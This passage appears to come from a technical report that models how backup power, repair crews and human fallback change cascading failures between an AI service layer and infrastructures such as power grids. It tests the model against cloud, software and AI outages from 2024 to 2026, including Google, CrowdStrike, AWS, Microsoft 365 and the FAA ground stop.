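Google's London data center had batteries and diesel generators, so a cut cable should not have stopped it. The basic model leaves out such equipment, so a node stops the moment its partner does. To include backup power, we give each dependency a grace period T, the time a node keeps working after it loses that support. Losing the support then stops the node only if the outage lasts longer than T.

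### What a grace period does to q and s

Suppose outages last μ hours on average and, like the repair times compared earlier, follow an exponential distribution. A fraction e^(−T/μ) of them outlasts T, so the effective reliance is

q_eff = q · e^(−T/μ).

This formula, derived in this report, also applies to s. Batteries and generators at an AI site lower s for power, and a stored switching schedule at a substation lowers q. If outages average 2 hours, 15 minutes of battery power lowers the effective reliance by 12%, and 8 hours of generator power lowers it by 98%.

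The second figure depends heavily on the exponential assumption, which makes very long outages almost impossible. The last column of the next table, also derived here, keeps the average outage at 2 hours, but 95% of outages average 1 hour and the other 5% average 21 hours.

| Grace period T | Outages that outlast T, exponential | Outages that outlast T, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 79% |
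| 2 hours | 37% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 12 hours | 0.25% | 2.8% |
| 48 hours | practically none | 0.5% |

With the mixed outages, backup prevents the many short interruptions and leaves a few long ones. Without backup, 100 outages cause 200 hours of lost service. With 8 hours of backup, only three or four outages interrupt service, but each interruption lasts about 21 hours after the backup runs out, for a total of 72 lost hours. The backup removes 97% of the interruptions but only 64% of the lost hours. Because interruptions become rare, staff also get little practice at handling them.

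An average reliance can mislead in a second way. If every AI site has 8 hours of fuel, s for power is zero in a 7-hour blackout and close to 1 in a 9-hour one, and no blackout has the effective s of 0.018. In the quick estimate for the loop between the grid and the AI layer, q = 0.9 and s = 1 multiply a small loss by 10, while the effective s gives a factor of only 1.02. The actual factor is 1 in 98% of blackouts and 10 in the other 2%. The modeler should therefore run the cascade separately for each length of outage, as with ordinary and stressed days.

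Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, do something similar for the 552 buildings that house Europe's internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to each other. In their simulation a building goes offline only when a blackout outlasts its backup. Operators do not publish how much backup each building has, so in one test half of them have 15 minutes of battery, a quarter have 12 hours of fuel and a quarter have 48 hours. If AI sites had the same mix, s would rise in steps as each type of backup ran out. The last column shows how much the loop would multiply a small loss in the AI layer at q = 0.5.

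| Length of blackout | s for power | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| under 15 minutes | 0 | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes to 12 hours | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 12 to 48 hours | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| over 48 hours | 1 | 2.0 |

### Cascades that run on a clock

Grace periods give a length in hours to the rounds of the basic cascade, which otherwise have none. In the fully dependent pair from the first section, the loss of 55% of the AI nodes led to total collapse in the seventh round. Before then, damage crossed from the AI layer to the grid three times and back three times. If a substation can work for 1 hour without AI and an AI site for 12 hours without the grid, the collapse takes 39 hours. With only 15 minutes of battery at the AI sites, it takes under 4 hours.

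In the slower case, the grid falls to about 30% after one hour, but the AI layer loses nothing more until hour 13. If engineers restore the failed AI sites before then, and the substations restart when AI service returns, the cascade ends after its second round.

Physicists have studied repair during a cascade, but mostly measure time in rounds rather than hours. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro and La Rocca, 2015) models crews that repair each failed node bordering the largest working component with probability γ. The system survives a small enough initial loss without repair, and repair cannot save it from one that is too large. Between these extremes, repairs halt the cascade and restore the whole system if γ is above a critical value that depends on the initial loss. Below that value, the system collapses abruptly.

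La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, reconnect whole fragments instead of single nodes. Each isolated fragment rejoins the giant component with probability γ, as a temporary line might reconnect an islanded town, and resilience rises with γ. Stippinger and Kertész (2013), in *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing*, let new links form around failed nodes. They also subject square lattices to a steady stream of random failures instead of applying all the initial damage at once. *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (2015) is about which repairs best restore interacting networks.

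A grace period would raise γ by giving crews longer to work in each round. If a crew has a 10% chance per hour of repairing a node, γ is 10% for one-hour rounds and 72% for twelve-hour rounds. Whether this is enough to cross the critical value depends on the network. It also depends on whether crews can travel, communicate and find spare parts during the event, which the formula for γ assumes.

Operators also have more time close to the threshold because cascades there go through a lull. Shnerb (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, describes the start of a critical cascade as a branching process in which each failing node causes, on average, one more to fail. This accounts for the lull seen in the early simulations. If each round of failures also takes hours, a system could spend days in the lull and still be repairable. A much larger initial loss produces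 no lull.

### How long real backup lasts

Google Cloud has described its data centers' power supply as having three tiers: the grid, generators with stored fuel, and batteries for short interruptions. The batteries only have to last until the generators start. At the London site they last about five minutes.

Shreedhar and colleagues cite a standard from the Uptime Institute, an industry body that rates data centers, that requires enough fuel for 12 hours at full design load. One large cloud operator says it stores enough for up to 48 hours. A refueling contract can extend either period as long as the trucks arrive. The next table compares these grace periods with blackouts that Shreedhar and colleagues compiled from official investigations.

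| Blackout | Duration | 15 minutes of battery | 12 hours of fuel | 48 hours of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, August 2019 | 15 to 45 minutes | mostly too short | enough | enough |
| Continental Europe, November 2006 | under 2 hours | too short | enough | enough |
| Spain, April 2025 | 16 hours | too short | too short | enough |
| Italy, September 2003 | up to 18 hours | too short | too short | enough |
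| Texas, February 2021 | nearly 3 days, 4 for some customers | too short | too short | too short |

Extending backup from 12 to 48 hours changes whether a site goes offline only if the blackout lasts between 12 and 48 hours. Shreedhar and colleagues also simulate a split of the European grid in which only the largest fragment keeps power. If every exchange site has 12 hours of fuel, none goes offline in the first 12 hours, and about 52% go offline immediately afterward. If a quarter of the sites have 48 hours of fuel instead, a 16-hour blackout takes 39% offline. Sites with identical backup can fail at the same time, just as sites running identical software can.

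Other nodes have very different grace periods. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission ordered eight hours of backup power at mobile masts, but the rule never took effect. California later required 72 hours at masts in areas at high risk of wildfire. Emergency generators in US hospitals must take over the most critical circuits within 10 seconds, and hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside help. These figures cover only electricity, so a hospital with full fuel tanks may still have no grace period for a remote AI service if its only data connection fails.

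A portable payment terminal has its own battery, so its grace period for a power cut is several hours. Most purchases also need an answer from the customer's bank, and the grace period for that dependency is a few seconds unless the bank allows offline approval.

A node that needs several things at once can keep working only as long as the shortest of their grace periods. If an AI site has 12 hours of fuel but its network equipment has 4 hours of battery, it can't serve remote customers after the first 4 hours of a regional blackout.

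### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, an overvoltage in southern Spain tripped power stations, and Spain and Portugal soon lost all grid power. The grid came back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to Shreedhar and colleagues, data centers in both countries switched to backup power and kept running. But traffic at four large Iberian internet exchanges fell by 33% to 70%, and networks as far away as Morocco and Angola, which send traffic through the peninsula, had disruptions.

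Telecom service outside the data centers held up less well. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, measured an immediate drop in traffic of about half in Portugal and 60% in Spain. Five hours later, traffic was down about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain. The first drop probably came from home routers and office equipment with no backup, and the slow decline that followed is consistent with batteries at masts and in phones running down, though traffic counts cannot separate these causes.

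The event also tests the 12-hour rule. Removing all Spanish and Portuguese substations from the simulation takes down 29 buildings. With 12 hours of fuel, the 13 exchanges that operate only from Spain would have gone offline four hours before the grid returned, and the 6 that operate only from Portugal would have been exactly at the limit. But eight operators reported that their data centers kept running, either because they had more fuel than the standard requires or because local power returned before the whole grid did. The rule overstated the building outages, and it also left out much of the lost traffic because it doesn't account for customers losing power.

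An AI layer housed in those data centers would probably have kept working through the blackout, but with few customers able to reach it. In terms of the star equations, s for power stayed near zero for 16 hours, while the substations and many of the telephone exchanges and masts were already down for other reasons. The feedback from the grid to the AI layer, which was so damaging in the equations, would hardly have started.

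### Google's London outage, October 20, 2026

In London the backup failed much sooner. The data center normally draws power from two feeds, A and B, and has a standby connection that staff can switch to by hand. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a generator test on October 14 revealed problems, so engineers opened the breaker on feed B for repairs and left feed A to carry the whole load. At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, a fault in an underground cable outside the site cut feed A.

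The generators should then have started. A pair of industrial controllers, one active and one in reserve, decides when to start them by checking the feeds for voltage. The sensor for feed B was on the grid side of the open breaker, where the cable was still live. Both controllers ran identical logic, so both registered a healthy supply that could not reach the building, and neither sent the start signal. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controllers blocked it because of the same reading. The batteries ran out, and at 7:00 the servers began to lose power. Staff moved the site by hand to the standby connection, which delivered power at 7:54, and the data halls had electricity again at 8:20.

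Service returned much more slowly. Storage devices had lost power without shutting down properly. To avoid losing data, engineers held back other services while the devices recovered. They began readmitting traffic at 11:45. By 13:08, 99.5% of the virtual machines were healthy.

Published durations differ because they use different end times. Google Cloud gives 6 hours and 8 minutes, from 7:00 to 13:08, and its incident history lists the same figure. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, published before Google's report, gives roughly eight hours, which matches the closure notice posted at 15:03. Six hours is the better figure for the main disruption, but some customers waited longer, and the last affected databases in one service did not recover until 19:00.

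For a model, the difference in length between the power failure and the service failure matters more than the choice between six and eight. The servers had no electricity for about 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted more than four times as long. A two-hour grace period would have protected a customer if service had returned with the power, but it was too short for the actual disruption. The model has to add restart time to every outage that outlasts the backup, so a buffer that is one minute too short can lead to hours of lost service.

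Revolut was among the worst affected. Its customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. ITPro also lists the retailer Screwfix, the property site Rightmove and four banks (Lloyds Bank, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC) where some customers could not log in. The delivery firms DPD and Royal Mail were believed to be affected. The courts of England and Wales lost their video system for remote hearings. Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026) quotes the Criminal Bar Association's warning that barristers could not proceed with trials and other hearings. UK financial regulators, whose regime for critical suppliers already covers Google Cloud, asked the company for information.

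Only one of the region's three zones lost power, but customers in the other two also had trouble. Google Cloud says this was mainly because redirected work overloaded the remaining zones within minutes and some regional control services depended on components in the zone that lost power. Apigee X, a product that manages traffic between programs, keeps three copies of its data to survive the loss of a zone, but a scheduling error had put two of them in the zone that failed. Its errors lasted more than seven hours. Other products worked as designed. The database service Bigtable, for example, switched customers with copies elsewhere to the healthy copies.

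### A three-millisecond fault and a dead battery

The London fault lasted longer than the batteries, but long outages can also follow very brief faults. In the Netherlands, on July 15, 2026, the grid voltage dropped for three milliseconds, and some customers of the affected data center were still without service more than 14 hours later.

In that incident, according to Google Cloud (2026), the dip tripped the breakers on both grid feeds, and the site switched to machines that combine a spinning energy store with a diesel engine. Side B's machine took over, but side A's failed because of faulty electrical components, so the site tried to move three rows of servers from A to B. Two rows moved successfully, but an overload breaker cut off the third.

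Most of the affected equipment still had power and stopped because of heat. The dip had knocked out the controller for the cooling plant, so the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart. A second cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. One group of storage clusters shut down after little more than an hour, and after about two hours the hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit. Engineers then shut down the remaining machines they could reach. Google's report gives a total duration of 14 hours and 55 minutes, while its incident history lists 12 hours and 28 minutes. Only three specialized services failed, affecting 20 customers of one and 9 of another.

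Cooling therefore has its own grace period, which is one to two hours in this hall. Racks of AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers, so their grace period may well be shorter.

On March 29, 2025, a Google Cloud zone in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power, and the batteries that should have supplied power until the generators took over failed. Neowin's *Google's 'uninterruptible' power supply ironically interrupted Cloud with a six hour outage* (2025) quotes Google's explanation that engineers had to bypass the failed battery system before generator power could reach the servers. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025) puts the alert at 12:54 and the return of power at 14:49, and more stored fuel would not have helped during those two hours. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 10 minutes and affected more than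 20 services.

### Giving the backup a failure probability

None of these incidents fits the rule that a dependency acts only when the outage outlasts T. Three milliseconds is shorter than any grace period. The formula needs a second term, the probability f that the backup does not work at all:

q_eff = q · (f + (1 − f)e^(−T/μ)).

With f = 5%, outages averaging 2 hours and 8 hours of fuel, the effective reliance is 6.7% of q, compared with 1.8% if the backup never failed. Storing 48 hours of fuel lowers the 6.7% only to 5%. Once T is several times the average outage, spending on testing reduces reliance more than spending on larger tanks, except where long blackouts are likely.

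For backup power to work, the batteries must hold, the start signal must go out, the generators must run and the cooling must restart. If each of these four steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the backup fails about 4% of the time.

Nobody can calculate f from the three Google incidents, because the reports do not count the occasions when the backup worked. During the July 2026 disturbance in Virginia, for example, data centers drawing about 4,100 MW left the grid, mostly by switching to backup. The incidents do suggest that f is high during maintenance and construction. In London, feed B was open for repairs, and in the Netherlands, construction had removed the spare cooling source. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes a third case, from another cloud company, in which planned work on the power supply of a site in a temporary configuration caused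 several unannounced interruptions over a few hours. If a site spends 5% of the year under maintenance with f = 50% and the rest with f = 1%, its average f is about 3.5%. Almost three quarters of that comes from the maintenance periods, so an inventory made on an ordinary day would miss most of the risk.

Backups that share a design can also fail together. The two London controllers were supposed to back each other up, but a fault in their common logic disabled both. Other sites may have the same design. Google Cloud has committed to checking the controllers at its sites with similar layouts and equipment makers, and it has frozen planned maintenance at other similar sites.

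A shared fault in the backup enlarges the initial damage just as a shared software fault does. Suppose an AI layer has 20 equal sites, each with f = 5%, all in a region that loses power. If the backup failures are independent, five or more sites fail in about 0.3% of blackouts, enough to pass the 24% limit of the running example. If one design fault shared by all the sites causes the failures, all 20 fail in 5% of blackouts. These figures were calculated for this report and assume that f is known, though in practice it is not.

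Repeated outages can reduce backup time, because batteries must recharge and tanks must be refilled in between. In parts of Ukraine, attacks on the grid have left customers with power for only a few hours a day. A mast with an eight-hour battery that charges for only three hours between blackouts may start the next one with less than eight hours of backup. The model should carry the remaining charge forward from one outage to the next instead of resetting T.

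### People as a buffer

When an AI service stops, staff can often take over its work for a time. The previous sections counted the nodes where this is possible. It also has a grace period, which depends on how fast work arrives and how much unfinished work the operator can tolerate. If an operation receives λ tasks an hour, staff can do a share c of them, and the operation can carry a backlog of B tasks, then

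T = B/((1 − c)λ).

Suppose an AI tool clears 1,000 suspicious payments an hour, and the bank can hold no more than 2,000 payments before customers and shops start to fail in turn. If the tool goes down and staff can review only 600 an hour, the backlog grows by 400 an hour and reaches the limit in five hours. On a busy day with 1,400 suspicious payments an hour, it reaches the limit in two and a half. The same team can therefore keep a payment site running through one outage but not through an equally long one on a busier day.

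People also need time to act before another buffer runs out. In London, the switch to the standby connection took about an hour, but the batteries lasted only a few minutes. If switching times were exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, staff would finish within five minutes in 8% of cases, within 15 minutes in 22% and within two hours in 86%. Larger batteries and faster staff can partly substitute for each other. Google Cloud chose to make staff faster. The site's revised emergency procedure includes manual generator starts and transfers that staff should complete before the batteries run out, and the on-site team must now practice it twice per shift.

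If every substation has a three-hour grace period, ten crews that need an hour per substation can switch 30 of 50 substations to manual control before the other 20 stop. A fourth hour of battery would save ten more. Adding time helps the modeler here, because crews that look too few in the instant model may be enough with a longer T.

Human fallback weakens over longer outages, whereas a fuel tank can be refilled to the same level. Staff on extended shifts make more mistakes and need replacements, who may be hard to call if phones are also down. A modeler could represent this by letting c fall with each shift. The outage reports described here include no measurements of how quickly c falls in control rooms that have lost their AI tools, so for outages longer than a day, any T that relies on people is a guess until an operator has run a drill of that length.

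## Testing the model against cloud, software and AI outages

No one has observed a shared AI layer fail together with the four infrastructures that depend on it. Outages of cloud services and widely used software come closest to an experiment, because each removes a service that many sectors share, and investigators often publish what happened. The hubs in these outages were mostly not AI systems, so the outages test the model's mechanism more than its numbers.

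### What would count as a cascade

When a hub loses a share D of its capacity, an infrastructure with reliance q should lose about qD of its nodes at once. Infrastructures that use the same hub should fail together. Each should then also lose nodes that did not use the hub, because the first losses cut them off from the rest of their network. If the hub depends on those infrastructures, it should lose more capacity after they fail.

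A one-way shock matches only the first of these predictions. Sectors stop at the same time because each uses the hub directly, and they start again once the hub returns and they have restarted their systems. To show a cascade, an investigator would need to find nodes that failed without using the hub, or a second drop in the hub's capacity after the failures elsewhere.

The second drop may be too small to see. If a hub loses 30% of its capacity, with q = 0.1 and s = 1, the quick estimate d/(1 − qs) gives a final loss of 33%, and providers seldom publish capacity figures precise enough to show the extra three percentage points. An outage that ends before the data centers' batteries and fuel run out would have no visible second drop, because s for power is close to zero until then. A case without returning damage is therefore evidence against a strong loop only if q was large and the infrastructure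 stayed down longer than the hub's backup lasted.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent its customers' computers a data file describing new attack patterns. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the file made the program check a 21st input value, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Reading past the end of the list crashed Windows, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

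Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. That percentage is the wrong value for D because the hub here is CrowdStrike's own software. The file crashed Windows computers that ran a recent version of that software and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Large organizations owned many of them. Banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centers in several US states lost systems, and airlines canceled about 5,000 flights worldwide that day, roughly 5% of the schedule. Crashing a random 1% of the world's computers would probably have done much less harm.

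Repairs took far longer than the fault itself lasted. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the fault. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, more than its competitors, and said that its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into the airline's recovery.

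Delta's losses grew after the first hours because of a backlog inside the company. The disruption did not spread back to the hub, since CrowdStrike's servers kept running throughout and no blackout that could have threatened them is known to have followed.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of October 20, 2025, began in US-EAST-1, the Northern Virginia region, and spread from one Amazon service to another. In its summary, Amazon traces the start to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. Two automated processes that maintain the database's internet address interfered with each other and left the address empty. Programs that needed the database could no longer find it, although it was intact.

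Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its records of available machines, which it kept in DynamoDB. When the database returned, this system tried to renew so many records at once that it made no progress, and customers could not start new virtual servers. After engineers cleared that backlog, new servers came up before their network settings arrived. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, then failed health checks and took working capacity out of service. The disruption lasted a little over 14 hours.

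The Amazon outage resembles the model's rounds more closely than the CrowdStrike outage does. Separate systems depended on one another and each failure caused the next, though all of these systems belonged to one company. Outside Amazon, the outage hit Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the payment app Venmo, Coinbase, Lloyds Bank, the UK tax authority and the AI search company Perplexity, but their failures caused no further damage at Amazon. Virtual servers that were already running mostly kept running, so customers who needed nothing new from the region that day behaved somewhat like autonomous nodes.

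### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for most of a day on November 12 and 13, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a software change in July had introduced a defect in the Windows gateway servers that accept customers' connections and pass them on. Under heavy load, requests inside one Windows process queued for the same lock, which used up the server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had missed the problem because they ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the change had run worldwide for over three months without trouble.

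Three ordinary conditions then coincided. Fifteen hours earlier, a routing fault had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that Exchange uses. North American traffic was at its daily peak. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but in its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Either way, the missing capacity would have been harmless without the defect.

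**Overload inside the hub.** The gateways failed one after another because automatic systems sent each failed server's traffic to the servers that remained. With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining one carries about 16% more than its normal load; with half gone, it carries twice its normal load, and with 80% gone, five times. Microsoft lost more than 80% of its North American gateway servers in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded them too, because the barriers meant to separate the regions failed.

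Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the outage's spread using traffic data from many broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed in Santiago at 17:33 UTC and in Chicago a minute later, and by 17:52 it had also collapsed in London, Brazil and India. An hour after the collapse began, worldwide Exchange traffic was down 84%. It began to recover at about 11:20 UTC the next morning, almost 18 hours after the first drop. Microsoft counts nearly 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 UTC the next day, because it includes the first errors and the last repairs, while the 18 hours cover the time when most of the hub was down.

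The star equations don't model overload. An analyst who set D to the 14% of capacity that was missing before the overload spread would predict a minor event, but the hub lost most of its capacity. For a hub that shifts load automatically, D has to be the loss after overload has spread inside the hub.

Servers failed again as soon as they came back, because millions of customers' email programs and phones kept trying to connect. Infoblox measured connection attempts up to 68% above normal while responses were about 73% below normal. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, in which the waiting demand keeps the system down after the original fault has gone.

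If gateways normally run at half of their capacity, half of the fleet can carry normal traffic, but with 68% more attempts the operator needs 84% of the fleet back before service is stable. At 60% normal use, even the whole fleet would fall slightly short. This assumes that a retry uses as much server capacity as an ordinary connection, which may overstate the effect. An operator can avoid this problem by readmitting customers in groups, as Google did in London, and Microsoft has announced load shedding as one of its measures.

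By retrying, the dependents damage the hub, and this requires no reliance s, since a gateway does not depend on anybody's phone. The customers harmed the hub through their demand, just as the data centers that dropped off the grid in Virginia did. An AI layer could face the same problem if thousands of automated programs repeated their requests during an outage, perhaps faster than people's email programs do, but no published measurement covers that case.

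Microsoft runs two gateway systems that it built differently so that services can move between them. When a fault disabled most of one system, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other and recovered much earlier than Exchange, which had no alternative path. Their calendar and presence features still failed where they needed Exchange data. A second support therefore worked for the services that had one. But the same arrangement also contributed to the outage. That morning, a switch made to protect Teams had moved its traffic onto the Exchange gateways, and the added load helped bring down Exchange in the afternoon.

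It also preserved a tool the repair crews needed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that engineers struggling to coordinate exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats. If Teams had stayed down, Microsoft might have faced the problem Facebook had in 2021, when the outage disabled the tools needed to fix it.

Each server also needed a slow repair. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps: taking the server out of service, restarting it, installing the correction, restarting it again and returning it to the pool. Microsoft could not simply go back to the previous version, because its rollback tools were not designed to reverse a change made months before. Staged rollout had not helped either. The July change reached every region slowly, but the fault appeared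 only under conditions that came later, so adding more short stages would not have caught it.

The Microsoft outage drew 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours, according to Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, which uses data from a platform his employer runs. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email, and New Zealand paused visa processing. Some UK police forces lost email and online reporting but still answered emergency calls. The Indian airline IndiGo kept flying, but its email support was disrupted, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Reuters, as cited by IBTimes UK, reported delayed trading at some firms.

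In most of these places, people lost one means of communication but still had a slower one. The wider internet did not degrade. Kehoe found no change in the delay between phones and the servers that deliver much of the web's content. The communications sector therefore kept working while a service that runs on it failed.

His data also show that user reports can be misleading. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own provider. Someone relying on complaint counts would have wrongly concluded that Gmail had failed along with Outlook.

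### A control: five failures in five days

Several other large systems failed in the days around the Microsoft outage, and many people assumed the failures were connected. The following times are in US Eastern Time.

| Failure | Start | Reported cause | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Thursday, November 12, 11:20 a.m. | Hidden defect exposed by load | Offices, hospitals and governments lost email |
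| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Friday, 3:30 p.m. | Flood of messages from routers | Flights across the US stopped |
| Workday (payroll and staffing software) | Friday | Fault in its disaster recovery system | Employers lost a workplace tool |
| JPMorgan Chase | Monday, November 16 | Bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Payments with other banks slowed |
| United Airlines | Monday afternoon | A system outage of its own | Departures delayed |

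Fox 32 Chicago's *Tech outages disrupt Chicago flights, email, banking and workplace tools* reports that experts saw no evidence of a link between the outages. The timing also counts against one, since Microsoft's impact ended at 11:10 a.m. Eastern on Friday, more than four hours before the FAA's trouble began. TechRadar's *FAA grounds all US flights due to 'telecommunication outage'* reports that Microsoft and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin both said they saw no connection. The FAA had announced a wider rollout of an AI-based airspace planning system the day before the ground stop, but TechRadar calls any tie between the two conjecture, since that rollout had started in September.

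A cluster like this is less surprising than it looks. Suppose 30 failures large enough for national news happen each year, independently and at random times. The chance of three or more in a particular five-day period is under 1%, but a year has 73 such periods, and the chance that at least one has three or more is about 46%. If smaller events also count, bringing the total to 100 a year, roughly 60% of years have a five-day period with at least five failures. Both annual failure rates are assumptions, and an analyst should decide which failures count before looking at when they happened.

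The failure behind the FAA's ground stop spread within the agency, although the week gives no evidence of a cascade between sectors. Crews from the contractor L3Harris were replacing copper lines with fiber at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. That work appears to have set off problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where crews had changed equipment about three weeks earlier, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that control high-altitude traffic.

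The parties disagree about the root cause. L3Harris (2026) attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fiber. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, quotes the router maker's reply that the device worked as the installer had configured it. In its account dated November 15, the FAA left the question open. The answer matters to a modeler because a configuration error at one site and an incompatibility between two router types imply very different values of D for the next event. The FAA took the wider danger seriously enough to switch off the flooding function on about 60 similar routers.

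The FAA did not lose all of its radio and radar. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began and that controllers brought them down safely. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution. With 77% of the centers unstable, officials stopped all ordinary departures until 8:15 p.m. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop.

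The hub model does not include operators' decisions to close working nodes because they no longer trust their data. A simple way to add this behavior is to assume that operators shut down the rest of a network once a given share of it is unstable. This assumption produces a sudden drop even where the equations give a smooth decline, and for aviation the shutdown is the safe outcome.

The damage from Chase's bug spread one step and stopped. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks may have waited longer for payments involving Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Chase told reporters that the slowness affected others only in transactions with Chase. The payment network Zelle kept running, and IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that Chase was posting transactions normally by about 6:30 p.m. A payment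 between banks needs both to be working, so a bank that fails loses its links to all the others. But banks that cannot pay Chase for an afternoon can still pay one another, and no second bank failed. In the cascade model, the banking network would be in trouble only if most banks lost most of their links.

United's problem delayed departures for about an hour, according to KTVU's *Major tech, bank and airline outages disrupt millions across the US*. Its aircraft in flight were unaffected. The delay was too short to show anything about how outages spread.

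### When the AI service itself disappears

Failures of AI services are the most relevant to an AI layer, but there is less public information about them than about cloud and software failures. A government order caused the largest one.

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, for all customers on the evening of June 12, 2026. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, attributes the withdrawal to a US Commerce Department directive that barred access by any foreign national. Anthropic could not check nationality as requests arrived, so it had to disable the models for Americans as well. The consultancy reports roughly 90 minutes' notice.

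D was therefore 100% for these two models, even though the order was aimed at only some of their users. The size of the loss depended on which customers the provider could cut off separately. If Anthropic had verified its customers' nationality beforehand, the same order would have removed only some of them. A modeler can ask a provider which groups these are and treat any order whose targets don't match them as an order against everyone.

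The ninety minutes also give customers a grace period to move to another model. If the time they needed were exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours, about 53% would finish before the switch-off. With a mean of one day, about 6% would. Many operators would need much longer, because they test a replacement before connecting it to equipment.

Pivot Point Security puts the outage at thirteen days, but it counted while the models were still off, so the true figure is higher. A blackout of that length would exhaust every fuel supply described for data centers. Yet the account contains little about the effects. It mentions unnamed companies in finance, health care and software that found broken systems the next morning. The consultancy sells services to organizations worried about such losses, which gives it a reason to stress the harm. Neither it nor Lipczynski describes a power, payment,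 freight or telephone network that stopped.

Customers still had Anthropic's less capable models and those of its competitors. Pivot Point Security counts the later White House request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 as a second disappearance, but a delayed launch doesn't remove anything people already rely on. Plans for new projects should account for such delays, but the rate of withdrawals should not include them.

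The consultancy Haranas includes several Claude outages in August 2026 in a list of the year's ten biggest cloud outages. The listing shows that many users noticed them, but it doesn't provide a value for D or q. Haranas also cites trackers that logged more than 200 Claude incidents since late 2025, which typically took hours to repair. Frequent short failures may reduce reliance, because customers who experience one every week learn to keep a fallback.

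24 Канал's *Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites an Ookla analysis in which Claude had critical failures on 39 days out of 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A quarter has 90 days, so the 51 must be a subset, perhaps the days when at least one of the four assistants compared had trouble. If so, the figure would measure the share of those days on which Claude had critical failures, not how often it fails overall. The definition needs to be checked before the figure is used in a model.

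The consultancy also reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini went down at roughly the same time on April 20, 2026, and takes this as proof that the three cannot serve as backups for one another. If the outages shared a cause, this would be the most important case for the second-provider formulas, since β would be well above zero, but the consultancy names no cause. Incidents this common also overlap by chance. If Claude had some trouble on half of all days and each of the other two on one day in five, all three would have trouble on the same day about seven times a year. A failure at one company could also have sent its users to the others and overloaded them, connecting the outages without any shared equipment. And if the evidence is user complaints, the Gmail figures show how easily people report the wrong service. Comparing the three companies' server logs could settle which explanation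 is right.

During Microsoft's Exchange outage, OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with their Microsoft connectors, a narrower failure than some press accounts describe. OpenAI reported that new Microsoft connections might be broken and that the connector's tools were not working as expected, according to *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026). Anthropic identified a problem at an upstream provider that affected its Microsoft 365 connector. IBTimes UK adds that the connector's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) makes the broader claim that the Exchange failure triggered intermittent failures in Claude and ChatGPT, and Haranas also names OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected.

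A connector lets a chatbot read a customer's email and documents. It cannot do that when the email server is down, but the chatbot still answers other questions. In the model's terms, the AI services depended on Microsoft through a very weak link. Mawson's report makes a stronger claim than these notices support.

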